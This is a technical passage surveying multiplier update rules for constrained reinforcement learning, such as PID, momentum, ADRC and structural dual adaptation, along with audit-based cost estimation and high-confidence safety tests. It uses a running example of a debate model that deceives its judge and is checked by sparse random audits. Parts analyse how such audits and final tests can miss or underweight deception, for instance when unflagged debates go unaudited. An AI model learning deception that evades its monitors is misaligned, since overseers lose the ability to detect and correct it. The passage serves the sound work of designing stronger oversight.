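In Safety Gym, Stooke and colleagues used a proportional term to damp the oscillation they had found under dual ascent. On the button-pressing task with the four-legged robot, a K_P of 1 damped the oscillation at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200, and the robot still earned good rewards. They then varied K_I over several orders of magnitude on four tasks. For any K_I below 0.1, adding a proportional term reduced the total excess cost during training. Above 0.1, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference. Adding the term therefore widens the range of workable step sizes.

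Derivative control removed the remaining overshoot on the button-pressing task, both with and without a proportional term. In another test, the researchers raised the limit from 10 to 35 partway through training. With the derivative term, the cost climbed towards the new limit more gradually and overshot it less.

Yu and colleagues provide a broader comparison using archived runs from HASARD, a benchmark of six tasks, each with three levels of difficulty, whose agents receive only first-person camera images. PPO with PID control earned more reward than PPO with dual ascent in all 18 settings. Its average cost was within the limit in nine settings and never more than 5% above it, while dual ascent met the limit in three. Most of these figures average only three runs, but the pattern is consistent.

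Zhang and colleagues ran PID and dual ascent with PPO on four driving tasks, using the same gains on every task. On two of the tasks, PID exceeded the limit in a larger share of training episodes than dual ascent did. A K_P that works well on one task may therefore work poorly on another.

### Caps on the multiplier

A cap on the multiplier λ is a simpler defence against spikes. OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, includes a PID multiplier with a maximum penalty setting. The code adds the three PID terms, replaces a negative total with zero and limits the result to the maximum. It applies this maximum only if sum normalisation and difference normalisation are both off. With difference normalisation on, it caps λ and the integral term at 1 instead. With only sum normalisation on, λ has no cap. Zhang and colleagues list a maximum penalty of 100 for their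 PID runs but also turn on sum normalisation, so that maximum would have no effect in OmniSafe's published code.

The ordinary maximum in OmniSafe limits λ but not the integral term, so it does not prevent windup. In the earlier example where the integral term reached 22.5, a maximum of 15 would hold λ at 15 for the first 300 iterations of the recovery, but λ would still take 500 iterations in total to return to 10.

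A cap that is too low makes the limit unenforceable. If the developer caps λ at 8 and B rises to 12, the model violates in 4% of debates however many violations the auditors find. Yu and colleagues show that a cap of at least Δ/σ prevents this for policies stored as tables. Here σ is the margin by which a reference policy stays below the limit, and Δ is the most reward that any policy could gain over that reference policy. In the debate example with B = 10, a model that never violates has a margin of 0.01, and violations can add at most 0.5 to the reward. The condition therefore gives a cap of 50, although 9 would be enough. Yu and colleagues used a cap of 10 in their experiments.

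A cap also lowers the average penalty if it cuts off the noisy spikes after a finding but leaves the dips after clean batches. Only a rule with an integral term can make up the difference, because that term can rise.

### Why momentum makes oscillation worse

Sohrabi and colleagues propose a rule called νPI, which has a smoothed proportional term and no derivative term. It changes λ by

κ_i·e + κ_p·(ξ − previous ξ),

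where e is the measured excess, and ξ is a moving average of e that keeps a share ν of its old value. With ν = 0, this is an ordinary proportional-integral controller. Sohrabi and colleagues leave the model's own optimizer unchanged, so a developer can add the rule to an existing training program.

They also prove that νPI includes the usual forms of momentum as special cases. The algebra shows what momentum does to a multiplier. Dual ascent with step size α and momentum β is the νPI rule with ν = β, κ_i = α/(1 − β) and

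κ_p = −αβ/(1 − β)².

Because of the minus sign, momentum acts as a proportional term in the wrong direction. With α = 1 and β = 0.9, κ_i is 10 and κ_p is −90. In the debate example, a K_P of +100 doubled the damping, so a term of −90 would remove most of the original damping if the smoothing caused no delay.

Sohrabi and colleagues tested several update rules on a hard-margin support vector machine, a simple classifier that must place every training example on the correct side of a boundary with room to spare. Each example has its own multiplier. They tuned each rule and ran it for 5,000 steps. Only νPI reached the correct multipliers, while the others, including common momentum methods, oscillated or settled on incorrect values. Every rule still classified all the training examples correctly. The test is strong evidence about oscillation without noise, because the program calculated every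 constraint exactly.

When audits are rare, momentum looks better than it is, because it smooths the logged values of λ but delays the effect of each finding without reducing it. With α = 1 and β = 0.9, a finding instead of a clean batch raises λ by 0.05 at first and by 0.5 in total over the next few dozen iterations. Plain dual ascent with η = 10 adds the same 0.5 at once. A positive κ_p has the opposite problem, because it responds as early to a chance finding as to a real rise in violations unless ν is close to 1.

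### Optimistic updates

The optimistic gradient method, another special case of νPI, assumes that the next change in the excess will resemble the last one. It updates the multiplier by

λ ← max(0, λ + η(2e − previous e)).

Without clipping, this update is a proportional-integral rule in which both gains equal η. An optimistic primal-dual method applies the same kind of forecast to the policy update.

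The forecast matters most when the task itself provides no damping. In the debate variant where every violation adds the same reward, suppose the step sizes make a full cycle last about 63 iterations. If the policy and λ each respond to the other's previous value, ordinary updates make the swings grow by 0.5% per iteration, reaching 2.7 times their original size after 200 iterations. Optimistic updates make them shrink by 0.5% per iteration, to about a third of their original size over the same period.

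Because the swings shrink, the method can have a last-iterate guarantee, which applies to the policy at the end of training. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' guarantee for dual ascent covers only average behaviour over a long period, so the final policy can still be far from the limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, a successor to Safe RLHF, proves a last-iterate guarantee for constrained language-model alignment. Such a guarantee is valuable because developers normally release one final model.

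In the debate example, optimism adds little damping to the λ update because its gain is tied to η. At η = 10 it increases the damping by 10%, compared with 100% for a K_P of 100. The small gain also keeps the spikes mild. A finding after a clean batch raises λ by 0.9, and the next clean batch lowers it by 0.6, whereas dual ascent would raise it by 0.4 and lower it by 0.1. The variance of the forecast 2e − previous e is five times that of a single measurement. Most of the extra noise cancels at the next update, so it does not build up in λ.

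### A moving target and an estimate of the disturbance

Zhang and colleagues adapt active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). They treat every influence on the cost other than λ as a single disturbance, including sampling noise and the model's growing skill at earning reward. A small calculation called an observer estimates the disturbance from recent changes in the cost and λ, and the program adds this estimate to λ to cancel the disturbance.

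When the observer's equations are substituted into the update, the result is again a PID rule, with these gains:

- K_P = k_ap + ωk_ad
- K_I = ωk_ap
- K_D = k_ad + ω

Here k_ap and k_ad are fixed settings, and ω is the observer's speed. Raising ω strengthens all three terms at once. If the disturbance changes at a rate of at most L, the error in the observer's estimate of it eventually falls to L/ω or less. Both rules use the same cost readings, so the observer gets no information that PID lacks. In practice, the observer-based rule differs from PID because the program calculates a minimum for ω from the data and the rule follows a moving target instead of the limit d.

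The target starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to d. This avoids a large early excess that would wind up the integral term, but it permits early violations. If the debate model starts at a steady 10% and the target's speed setting is 0.1, one of the values the paper tested, the target is still 4.7% after 20 iterations and 1.4% after 50. Over the whole descent, it allows 1,800 more violations than the limit would.

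The paper's main tests used 12 robot tasks, four learning algorithms and five runs of each combination, with a limit of 25. The table gives the PPO results for four of the tasks.

| Task | Episodes over the limit, dual ascent | PID | ADRC | Average cost, ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, pressing buttons | 89.8% | 85.1% | 50.2% | 34.2 |
| Car, driving in a circle | 46.7% | 52.8% | 21.4% | 18.9 |
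| Race car, reaching a goal | 80.9% | 72.3% | 47.1% | 30.1 |
| Race car, pushing a box | 57.9% | 70.8% | 47.3% | 29.4 |

Averaged over five runs, ADRC reduced the share of episodes over the limit by 33% to 60% compared with PID. The paper's headline reduction of up to 74% matches a fall from 79.25% to 20.43% in a separate test of one setting, but two of its tables differ on which setting this was. One gives the 20.43% result for PPO on the race car's goal task, where PID had 79.25%. The other gives it for TRPO on the car's pushing task, where PID had 38.40%, which would make the reduction 47%. The five-run averages are therefore a better guide to what the method can do.

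The measure also favours cautious methods. A policy whose average cost is exactly 25 meets the constraint but may exceed 25 in about half of its episodes. On a one-legged hopping task, TRPO with ADRC exceeded the limit in 0.9% of episodes, compared with 39.3% for PID. Its average cost was 12.0, less than half the limit, and it earned about a quarter less reward. Some of the improvement comes from staying far below the limit, which a developer could also achieve by lowering d. But dual ascent had fewer episodes over the limit than ADRC when the race car had to press buttons and learned with DDPG or TD3, two algorithms that reuse old experience.

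Zhang and colleagues tested the moving target and the adjustable ω by removing them one at a time. On the race car's goal task with PPO, 33% of episodes exceeded the limit with the full method and 79% with PID. The two partial versions exceeded it in 54% and 65% of episodes, but which version produced which figure differs between the paper's two tables.

Zhang and colleagues also tested ADRC on a swimming robot with increasing levels of added noise. Without noise, 11.3% of episodes exceeded the limit. The two intermediate noise levels gave 10.9% and 5.9%, and the highest gave 24.0%. The reward fell steadily, from 35.7 to 12.4. They describe this as robustness, but at the noise level with the fewest violations the average cost was only 8.0. Increasing the noise seems to have made the robot overcautious at first and then unsafe. The table's only PID result for comparison, 35.4%, matches the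 noise-free PID run, so the test does not show whether ADRC tolerates noise better than PID.

Raw audits would cause more trouble than this noise did. To choose ω, the program divides changes in the curvature of the cost by changes in the cost and keeps the largest ratio. At a true violation rate of 1%, two successive batches of 20 audits give the same reading about 70% of the time, so the program would often divide by zero. Even when the ratio is usable, an isolated finding gives a value of 3. With the paper's settings of k_ap = 0.1 and k_ad = 0.01, that value requires an ω of at least 290, and the derivative term would then add about 14.5 to λ after one finding. The moving target is just as sensitive, because it also depends on the initial slope of the cost. If the first two readings differ by 5 points, the target is 18 points too high ten iterations later.

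For costs between 0 and 1, 20 sampled episodes per iteration and 300 iterations, the paper's bound on sampling error is 48 percentage points at 95% confidence. Reducing it to half a point would take about 188,000 audits per iteration. This is a worst-case bound, but the paper's guarantee that the cost stays near its target depends on it.

### Calculating the multiplier afresh from each batch

Yu and colleagues remove the accumulated sum altogether. In their method, Structural Dual Adaptation, λ depends only on the latest batch. They add a quadratic cost for large values of λ and a term that depends on the spread of episode costs. Together these replace the jump between zero and the cap, described earlier, with a continuous response. Between zero and the cap, λ satisfies

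λ = ρ(c + m − d).

Here c is the average cost in the batch and ρ is a fixed scale, which the paper writes as β. The number m is a weighted average of the same costs, with each episode weighted by exp((reward − λ × cost)/temperature). Episodes that earn high reward despite the penalty therefore count most. Because m depends on λ, a short numerical search finds the solution.

A rule with no stored sum cannot wind up, and it responds to a change in cost at once. If c + m rises by a small amount, λ rises by ρ/(1 + ρV) times that amount, where V is the weighted variance of the costs divided by the temperature. λ therefore moves less when costs vary widely between episodes. Since c and m are both positive, the penalty starts before the average cost reaches the limit. If every episode had the same cost, the penalty would start at half the limit.

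On HASARD, PPO with this rule met the cost limit in all 18 settings and earned more reward than any other method that met it. The results for this rule came from five new runs per setting, while those for most of the other methods came from three archived runs. On a walking task with a simulated ant, 6.7% of updates had a cost over the limit, compared with 38.7% for dual ascent, and the rewards were almost equal. On a two-legged walking task, the share fell from 41.7% to 13.0%. λ moved about ten times as much per update as under dual ascent. The method is smooth in that a small change in measured cost produces a small change in λ, but λ doesn't change slowly over time.

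Starting the penalty early explains only part of the result. Yu and colleagues also tested a version that compared m alone with half the limit, so that for constant costs its penalty started at the same point as the full method's and grew equally fast. On the ant task, 24.8% of this version's updates were over the limit, compared with 6.7% for the full method. On a swimming task, 74.1% were over the limit, compared with 27.1%.

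The debate example is a difficult case for this rule. With a temperature of 100 and no difference in the rewards, ρ must be about 1,000 to hold λ near 9 at a violation rate of 1%. This works well if measurements are exact, since a rise in B from 10 to 12 then moves the settled rate only from 1.0% to 1.1%. However, the paper's convergence proof requires a product of sensitivities to be below 1, and here it is about 17. A ρ of 50 would bring the product just below 1, but the model would then settle at a violation rate of about 5%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a gradually changing policy might still converge with the larger ρ.

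With 20 audits and ρ = 1,000, λ is zero after every clean batch and about 66 after a single finding. At a true violation rate of 1%, λ would be zero in 82% of iterations and would average about 13 instead of 9. A cap of 10 would make it switch between 0 and 10. Rare audits therefore bring back the abrupt switching that the method was designed to remove. The paper's error bound multiplies the errors in c and m by ρ, which is why a typical error of 2.2 percentage points in c alone can change λ by 22. The variance term helps little because a clean batch has no variance.

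### Moving part of the correction into the policy step

Belouadah and colleagues leave dual ascent as it is and add a temporary correction to the policy update. Their method, Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO), starts from the shortest change in the network's parameters that would bring the cost back to the limit, according to a straight-line prediction. The length of that change is the excess divided by the steepness of the cost, where steepness means the length of the cost's gradient. Correcting the whole excess at once would be risky with noisy gradients, so CSPO aims to remove only a fraction *a* of it. The policy update then uses an effective multiplier of

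λ + a × max(0, excess)/steepness².

If the excess is 2 percentage points, *a* is 0.5 and the steepness is 0.1, the correction adds 1 to λ. If the cost is twice as steep, it adds only 0.25, because a smaller increase in λ has the same effect on the cost. The correction resembles a proportional term that acts only above the limit and adjusts its own gain. It applies immediately after a violation, so the stored λ does not have to rise as far before the policy responds. Belouadah and colleagues prove that the correction leaves the solutions of the constrained problem unchanged.

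They measured how quickly a policy returned to the limit, how much reward it kept while returning, and how often it violated the limit during training. On navigation and walking benchmarks, they report faster recovery and higher reward within the limit than with earlier multiplier and penalty methods. The program estimated the excess and the steepness from batches in which every step had a recorded cost.

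Audits would make both estimates unreliable. The correction would be absent in more than half of iterations at a true violation rate of 3%, and would appear in 18% of them at exactly 1%, when it isn't needed. The steepness causes a further problem, because the gradient is zero after a clean batch and dividing by its square gives an enormous weight. Belouadah and colleagues clip the weight and smooth it over time, which prevents numerical failure when costs are plentiful. With four clean batches in five, the smoothed weight would stay near its ceiling, so the size of the correction after a finding would depend mainly on where the developer set the ceiling.

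Stooke and colleagues' method for handling changes in reward scale has a similar weakness. They multiply the cost gradient by the ratio of the two gradients' lengths, so that reward and cost have equal influence when λ is 1. With this scaling, training in Safety Gym stayed nearly the same when they multiplied or divided the rewards by 10. But when a batch of audits finds no violations, the cost gradient is zero and the ratio is undefined. A cost model that scores every debate would give both methods a gradient, but its errors would affect both the correction and λ.

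## Getting a steadier cost signal from the same audits

The update rules described so far use the measured violation rate without reducing its noise. A developer can also keep the rule and improve the measurement. The simplest way is to average successive audits. A cost model can add information from unaudited debates and help choose which debates to audit. If the measurement is still too uncertain, the developer can aim for a violation rate below the limit.

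### Recursive estimation of the excess

The augmented rule described earlier applies the penalty λ = max(0, u + ρ × excess), where u is the stored multiplier and ρ a fixed scale. Noise in the excess can make this rule settle in the wrong place. Liu, Chen and colleagues propose replacing the latest measurement with a running estimate y:

y ← (1 − γ)y + γ × (new measurement).

With a fixed γ, y would average over about 1/γ measurements and always retain some noise. γ therefore shrinks during training, in one test roughly as 1/k^0.55 at iteration k, so y averages over more and more measurements. The step sizes for the policy and u shrink faster, roughly as 1/k^0.8, so y has time to catch up with each change in the policy.

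They prove that the policy and the multiplier then converge with probability 1 to a correct solution, and that the error in y goes to zero, even if the number of measurements per iteration stays fixed. The proof covers smooth convex problems with unbiased measurements, so it does not extend to neural networks.

It also assumes the problem stays the same. If B rises from 10 to 12 late in training, the steps will already have shrunk, so λ will rise too slowly. The averaging window also grows slowly. With that test's settings, y covers about 9 iterations by iteration 300 and about 110 by iteration 30,000. With 20 audits per iteration and a true rate of 1%, y would still have a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points after 300 iterations.

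In the one-variable example, where the correct answer is 0 and direct sampling ended at −0.497, the running estimate gave an average result of 0.005. On the task with four constraints and the larger noise level, it reduced the average error in the objective from 0.37 to 0.0053, while a fixed γ of 0.1 gave 0.012. Ordinary dual ascent did about as well there, with an error of 0.0055, and did slightly better than the running estimate at the lower noise level. Recursive estimation therefore fixes the augmented rule, but in these tests the fixed rule had little or no advantage over dual ascent.

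### Separating the penalty from the stored multiplier

Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning, the method of Liu, Hu and colleagues, also uses the augmented rule, with u moving a fraction β of the way towards λ:

u ← u + β(λ − u).

The difference λ − u equals ρ times the excess, unless that would make λ negative, in which case it equals −u. This produces three behaviours:

- When the measured rate is above the limit, u rises in proportion to the excess.
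- When the measured rate is far enough below the limit to make λ zero, u shrinks towards zero by a fraction β per iteration.
- When u is already zero and the measured rate is below the limit, u does not change.

While λ is positive, this is a proportional-integral rule with K_P = ρ and K_I = βρ. With ρ = 100 and β = 0.1, the debate developer would get the same gains as in the earlier PID example. A batch with one finding instead of none would raise λ by 5 for one iteration and u by 0.5. The rule does not eliminate windup, because u never falls faster than it would under dual ascent with η = βρ.

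Liu, Hu and colleagues tested the rule on three small optimisation problems with noisy constraint measurements. They compared it with dual ascent and with an augmented rule that replaces u with λ at every step. The table shows how often the violation was below 0.05 late in each run.

| Problem | Dual ascent | Full replacement | Partial moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0% | 64% | 61% |
| Convex quadratic | 0% | 83% | 98% |
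| Mildly non-convex quadratic | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Dual ascent still had average violations of 0.24 to 0.60 late in the runs, so its step size may have been too small to reach the right multiplier in time.

Partial moves made the stored multiplier u move 100 to 200 times less than full replacement did. However, the policy responds to λ, and the gap between λ and u fluctuated almost as much as before. Since u hardly moved, λ must have changed by about as much as the gap did, which is about 40% more per step than under full replacement. This increase is expected if the errors are independent. Under full replacement, each error stays in λ, so λ wanders. Under partial moves, most of each error enters λ and leaves at the next step, so λ jumps more but stays closer to its centre.

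In a noisier version of the test, they added a running average of the constraint measurements. The gap between λ and u fluctuated about 60% less, but compliance fell from 100% to 54% on the linear problem and to 74% on the convex one. They attribute the drop in compliance to the delay that averaging causes. Another possible reason is that noise had been biasing the penalty upwards, giving the unfiltered runs an accidental safety margin. The paper lists no objective values for this test, so it does not show whether the unfiltered runs were overcautious.

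In their bound on the squared filtering error, halving γ roughly halves the part due to noise and quadruples the part due to delay. If the batch size is fixed, the bound on the method's overall error has a floor proportional to ρ times the standard error of one batch, and halving that floor takes four times as many audits per batch. Filters only combine audits from different iterations, so to learn more from each iteration, the developer has to use the other 980 debates.

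### Correcting a cost model with audits

A cost model can score every debate, but its errors bias the measured rate. Random audits can remove this bias by measuring how far the model is wrong on average. The developer adds two numbers:

(share of unaudited debates that the model flags) + (average of audit result minus model verdict in audited debates).

In the second term, a violation the model missed counts as +1, a false alarm as −1 and a correct verdict as 0. If the auditor is accurate, the estimate is right on average, however poor the model is. Statisticians call this prediction-powered estimation. It is closely related to doubly robust estimation, which gives the right answer if either the audit probabilities or the model's predictions are correct. A developer who picks debates at random knows the audit probabilities, so the first of these conditions is met.

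Suppose the true violation rate is 1%, and the model catches 80% of violations and flags 0.5% of honest debates. It then misses a violation in 0.2% of all debates and raises a false alarm in about 0.5%. The correction, averaged over 20 audits, has a variance of 0.000347. The flagged share of the other 980 debates adds 0.000013, for a total of 0.000360. Twenty audits without a model have a variance of 0.000495, so the model reduces it by 27%. The false-positive rate has a large effect because 99% of the debates are honest. If it were 0.1%, the total variance would be 0.000159, which is 68% lower than without the model.

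The estimate still jumps. With the 0.5% false-positive rate, all 20 audits agree with the model in 87% of iterations, which gives an estimate of about 1.3%. A single disagreement moves the estimate by 5 points, often to a negative value. The developer must keep these negative values, as with the Rogan–Gladen correction.

A poor model makes the estimate worse than audits alone. An 86%-accurate classifier, like the one considered earlier, would raise the variance more than twelvefold. The developer can prevent this by giving the model a weight w:

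(audited violation rate) + w × (share flagged among unaudited debates − share flagged among audited ones).

With w = 1, this is the same estimate as before, and with w = 0, it ignores the model. The best weight depends on how closely the model's verdicts follow the auditor's.

| Cost model | Best weight w | Reduction in variance at w = 1 | Reduction at the best w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, flags 0.5% of honest debates | 0.60 | 27% | 48% |
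| Catches 80%, flags 0.1% of honest debates | 0.87 | 68% | 70% |
| Catches 86%, flags 14% of honest debates | 0.06 | none | 4% |

The developer should choose w from earlier audits, since fitting it to the current 20 would introduce a bias.

A steadier estimate lets λ respond faster. In the earlier formula for how much the violation rate wanders, η multiplies the variance of the measurement. If the variance falls by 68%, the developer can use an η about three times as large without more wandering, provided the debate model adapts immediately. The excess violations needed to raise λ from 9 to 11 then fall from 800 to about 260. If the variance falls by 27%, they fall only to about 580.

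The policy update can use the same correction. Each debate's cost is the model's verdict. If an auditor disagrees with that verdict, the developer adds the difference multiplied by 50, because only one debate in 50 is audited. The model's verdicts then provide a cost gradient even when the audits find no violations, whereas raw audits alone would provide none. The occasional corrections are still large, so the policy still needs small update steps.

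### Auditing suspicious debates more often

The developer can also use the cost model to choose which debates to audit. In a typical batch of 1,000 debates, the model with the 0.5% false-positive rate flags 13, of which 8 contain violations. The other 987 debates contain two more violations. If the developer audits flagged debates more often and counts the violations found without adjusting for this, the measured rate will be far too high. Dividing each violation found by the probability that its debate would be audited removes this bias. A violation found in a debate with a 1 in 50 chance of being audited counts as 50 violations.

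| Use of the 20 audits | Weight of a violation in an unflagged debate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 at random | 50 | 2.2 points |
| 3 flagged and 17 unflagged | 58 | 1.2 points |
| 13 flagged and 7 unflagged | 141 | 1.7 points |

The best plan audits flagged debates at about 13 times the rate of unflagged ones but still uses most of the audits on unflagged debates. Auditing all 13 flagged debates would leave only seven audits for the unflagged group, which contains the violations the model missed. A single violation found in those seven audits would add 14 percentage points to the measured rate.

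Smaller audit probabilities produce even larger jumps. A violation found in a debate that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of an audit counts as 1,000 violations, which makes the measured rate at least 100%. The developer can cap such weights, but a cap makes the estimate too low because it undercounts violations to which the model gave a low probability. A minimum audit probability avoids large weights without adding bias. With a minimum of 1%, for example, one violation can add at most 10 percentage points to the measured rate.

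Concentrated auditing also takes longer to detect new kinds of violation. Suppose the debate model learns a kind of deception that the cost model never flags, and uses it in 3% of debates. Seven audits of unflagged debates would miss it in 81% of iterations, while 20 random audits would miss it in 54%. If the developer stopped auditing unflagged debates altogether, no weighting could include those violations in the estimate, and training would favour them.

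### Learning the cost from few labels

So far we have assumed that the developer already has a cost model. Two methods instead train one during reinforcement learning, using labels on selected episodes. Neither method picks episodes at random, so its labels cannot correct the measured violation rate the way random audits can.

Low and colleagues train a network to predict the probability that an episode is still acceptable. The prediction is a product of one factor per step, each between 0 and 1, and the cost of a step is the negative logarithm of its factor. A step that makes a violation much more likely has a small factor, and so a high cost. This turns a label on a whole episode into a cost for each step. To keep at least 90% of episodes acceptable, the method limits the average total cost to −ln 0.9, or 0.105.

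This limit is stricter than the original target because the average of a logarithm is never above the logarithm of the average. Suppose the network gives bad episodes a 1% probability of being acceptable and good ones 100%. A bad episode then has a cost of 4.6, so the limit allows at most 2.3% of episodes to be bad, compared with 10% under the target. With the debate developer's target of 1%, the limit would allow violations in only 0.22% of debates. The margin depends on how confident the network is, regardless of how many labels it was trained on.

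The table shows results for four of their robot tasks, with a cost limit of 25. The last column shows the reward for PPO with a multiplier when it received the exact cost of every step.

| Task | Labelled episodes | Average cost | Reward | Reward with exact costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, driving in a circle | 4,005 | 11.3 | 17.4 | 18.3 |
| Two-legged running robot | 2,749 | 22.4 | 2,373 | 3,008 |
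| One-legged hopper | 2,993 | 17.1 | 1,611 | 1,046 |
| Two-legged walker | 5,735 | 24.1 | 2,211 | 2,682 |

On the hopper, PPO with exact costs earned less and finished with a cost of 29.1, above the limit of 25. A simpler method that also had to learn both the costs and the limit exceeded 25 on five of eight tasks, even though it used 6,000 to 12,000 labelled episodes per run. Low and colleagues' method stayed within the limit on all eight.

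Chirra and colleagues assume that the limit is known and that each state is either safe or unsafe. An evaluator divides an episode into segments and marks a segment as unsafe if any state in it is unsafe. Every state then takes its segment's label, and the cost model learns to classify a state as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. With enough data, the model flags every unsafe state, but it may also flag safe states that often appear near them.

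The evaluator labelled between about 650 and 7,900 episodes per run. Seven tasks needed only one label per episode. On one of these, a car driving in a circle, about 1,060 labels were enough to reduce unsafe steps to 0.5%, though the average reward was 9.4, compared with 14.3 for the best run with known costs. In tasks with small obstacles, the robot touched them so briefly that the evaluator had to label every step. One navigation task used about 7,900 episodes of 1,000 steps each, or nearly 8 million step labels. The trained robot's average cost was 35.1, under the limit of 40, and its reward was 94% of the best run's with known costs.

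Low and colleagues ran this method on their eight tasks. It exceeded the limit on one and finished below a quarter of the limit on five. It needed fewer labels than their own method on two tasks and more on the other six.

The debate developer would collect 6,000 audits over 300 iterations, which is similar to these totals. But at a violation rate of 1%, only about 60 of them would contain a violation. Audits from early in training, when the model violates more often, are therefore especially valuable for training a cost model. An auditor who finds a flawed step can also record where it is, which gives the developer a step-level label for little extra work.

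Chirra and colleagues also found that discarding labels older than about two rounds of data collection made the policies too cautious. They suggest that a policy avoids states that the cost model misclassifies as unsafe, so the evaluator never sees those states again and cannot correct the mistake. The policy still visits unsafe states that the model misclassifies as safe, so new labels can correct those errors.

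Labels from one run can also be useful in later ones. Chirra and colleagues trained a cost model with a simple robot that only turns and moves forwards or backwards, then used it to train a four-legged robot without new labels. On the circle task, the four-legged robot trained with the reused cost model was unsafe in 0.18% of steps, compared with 0.63% when trained on the true costs, but its reward was about a quarter lower. A debate developer could start with a cost model from an earlier run and use random audits to check whether it still works.

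### Aiming below the limit

If the developer can't measure the violation rate accurately, a lower target reduces the risk of exceeding the limit unnoticed. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add such a margin to Safe RLHF. During training, their method requires

(average cost) + K × (standard deviation of the costs) ≤ d.

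K grows with the confidence required and shrinks as the number of samples rises. It has one term for the training batch and one for a set of prompts held back for a final test. At 90% confidence, the final-test term adds 0.04 standard deviations with 4,000 prompts and 0.59 with 20. Dual ascent enforces this pessimistic constraint the same way as an ordinary one.

After training, the program generates responses to the held-back prompts and calculates an upper confidence bound on the responses' average cost. It returns the new model only if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution, and the developer can keep the old model. If the average cost is normally distributed and future prompts resemble the held-back prompts, the probability of returning an unsafe model is at most a chosen δ.

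With δ = 10%, the method returned no unsafe model in 30 trials on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Thirty successes are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 9.5%, so they barely confirm the promised 10%. Every model passed the final test, so the trials give no evidence that the test can catch an unsafe one. In another experiment, the researchers trained one model at each of five limits. Both this method and Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only this method met those of −9 and −12.

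The margin did not seem to reduce helpfulness. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 judged the new model more helpful than the Safe RLHF model in 55% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. It judged the new model more harmless in 46% and less harmless in 29%. A stricter limit cannot raise the best achievable reward, so the gain in helpfulness must come from differences in training, chance, or a mismatch between GPT-4's judgment and the reward model.

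The guarantee covers the cost model's average score, not the rate of harmful responses. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels that give Safe RLHF's scores a fixed zero, so a limit of 0 doesn't correspond to a definite level of harm. The debate developer could avoid both problems by applying the final test to audit results instead of scores.

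However, the published form of the test would not work for rare audit findings. It uses Student's t-test, which estimates uncertainty from the spread of the sample. Twenty clean audits have no spread, so the upper bound is zero and the debate model passes. A model that violates in 3% of debates would pass this way more than half the time. The training constraint has the same weakness, because its margin disappears after every clean batch.

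The paper also offers a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any costs within a known range. To show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1%, this version would need about 15,000 audits that find no violations, compared with 299 for the exact bound described earlier.

Even with the exact bound, a small final test requires a large margin. The table assumes that the developer tests at 95% confidence against the 1% limit and wants an acceptable model to pass 90% of the time. The last column assumes B = 10 and compares the reward from the remaining violations with the 0.095 per debate that the model earns at a violation rate of exactly 1%.

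| Final audits | Findings allowed | Violation rate to aim for | Share of the extra reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.04% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.24% | 25% |
| 5,000 | 38 | 0.62% | 64% |
| 20,000 | 176 | 0.80% | 81% |

The lost reward here comes from deceiving the judge, so the developer may be glad to give it up. The loss matters more when the limit applies to behaviour that is sometimes useful, such as driving close to other cars.

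A lower target is also harder to hold. By the earlier formula, keeping the typical wander within half the target takes about 200 audits per response time for a 1% target, but about 820 for a 0.24% target. With 20 audits per iteration, λ would therefore take about 41 iterations to respond to a change instead of 10.

Repeated testing weakens the guarantee too. If a developer keeps training new models that are slightly over the limit, and gives each a fresh test with a 5% chance of wrongly passing it, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 40%. Reusing the same held-back debates doesn't solve this, because the developer would then select models that happen to do well on those debates.
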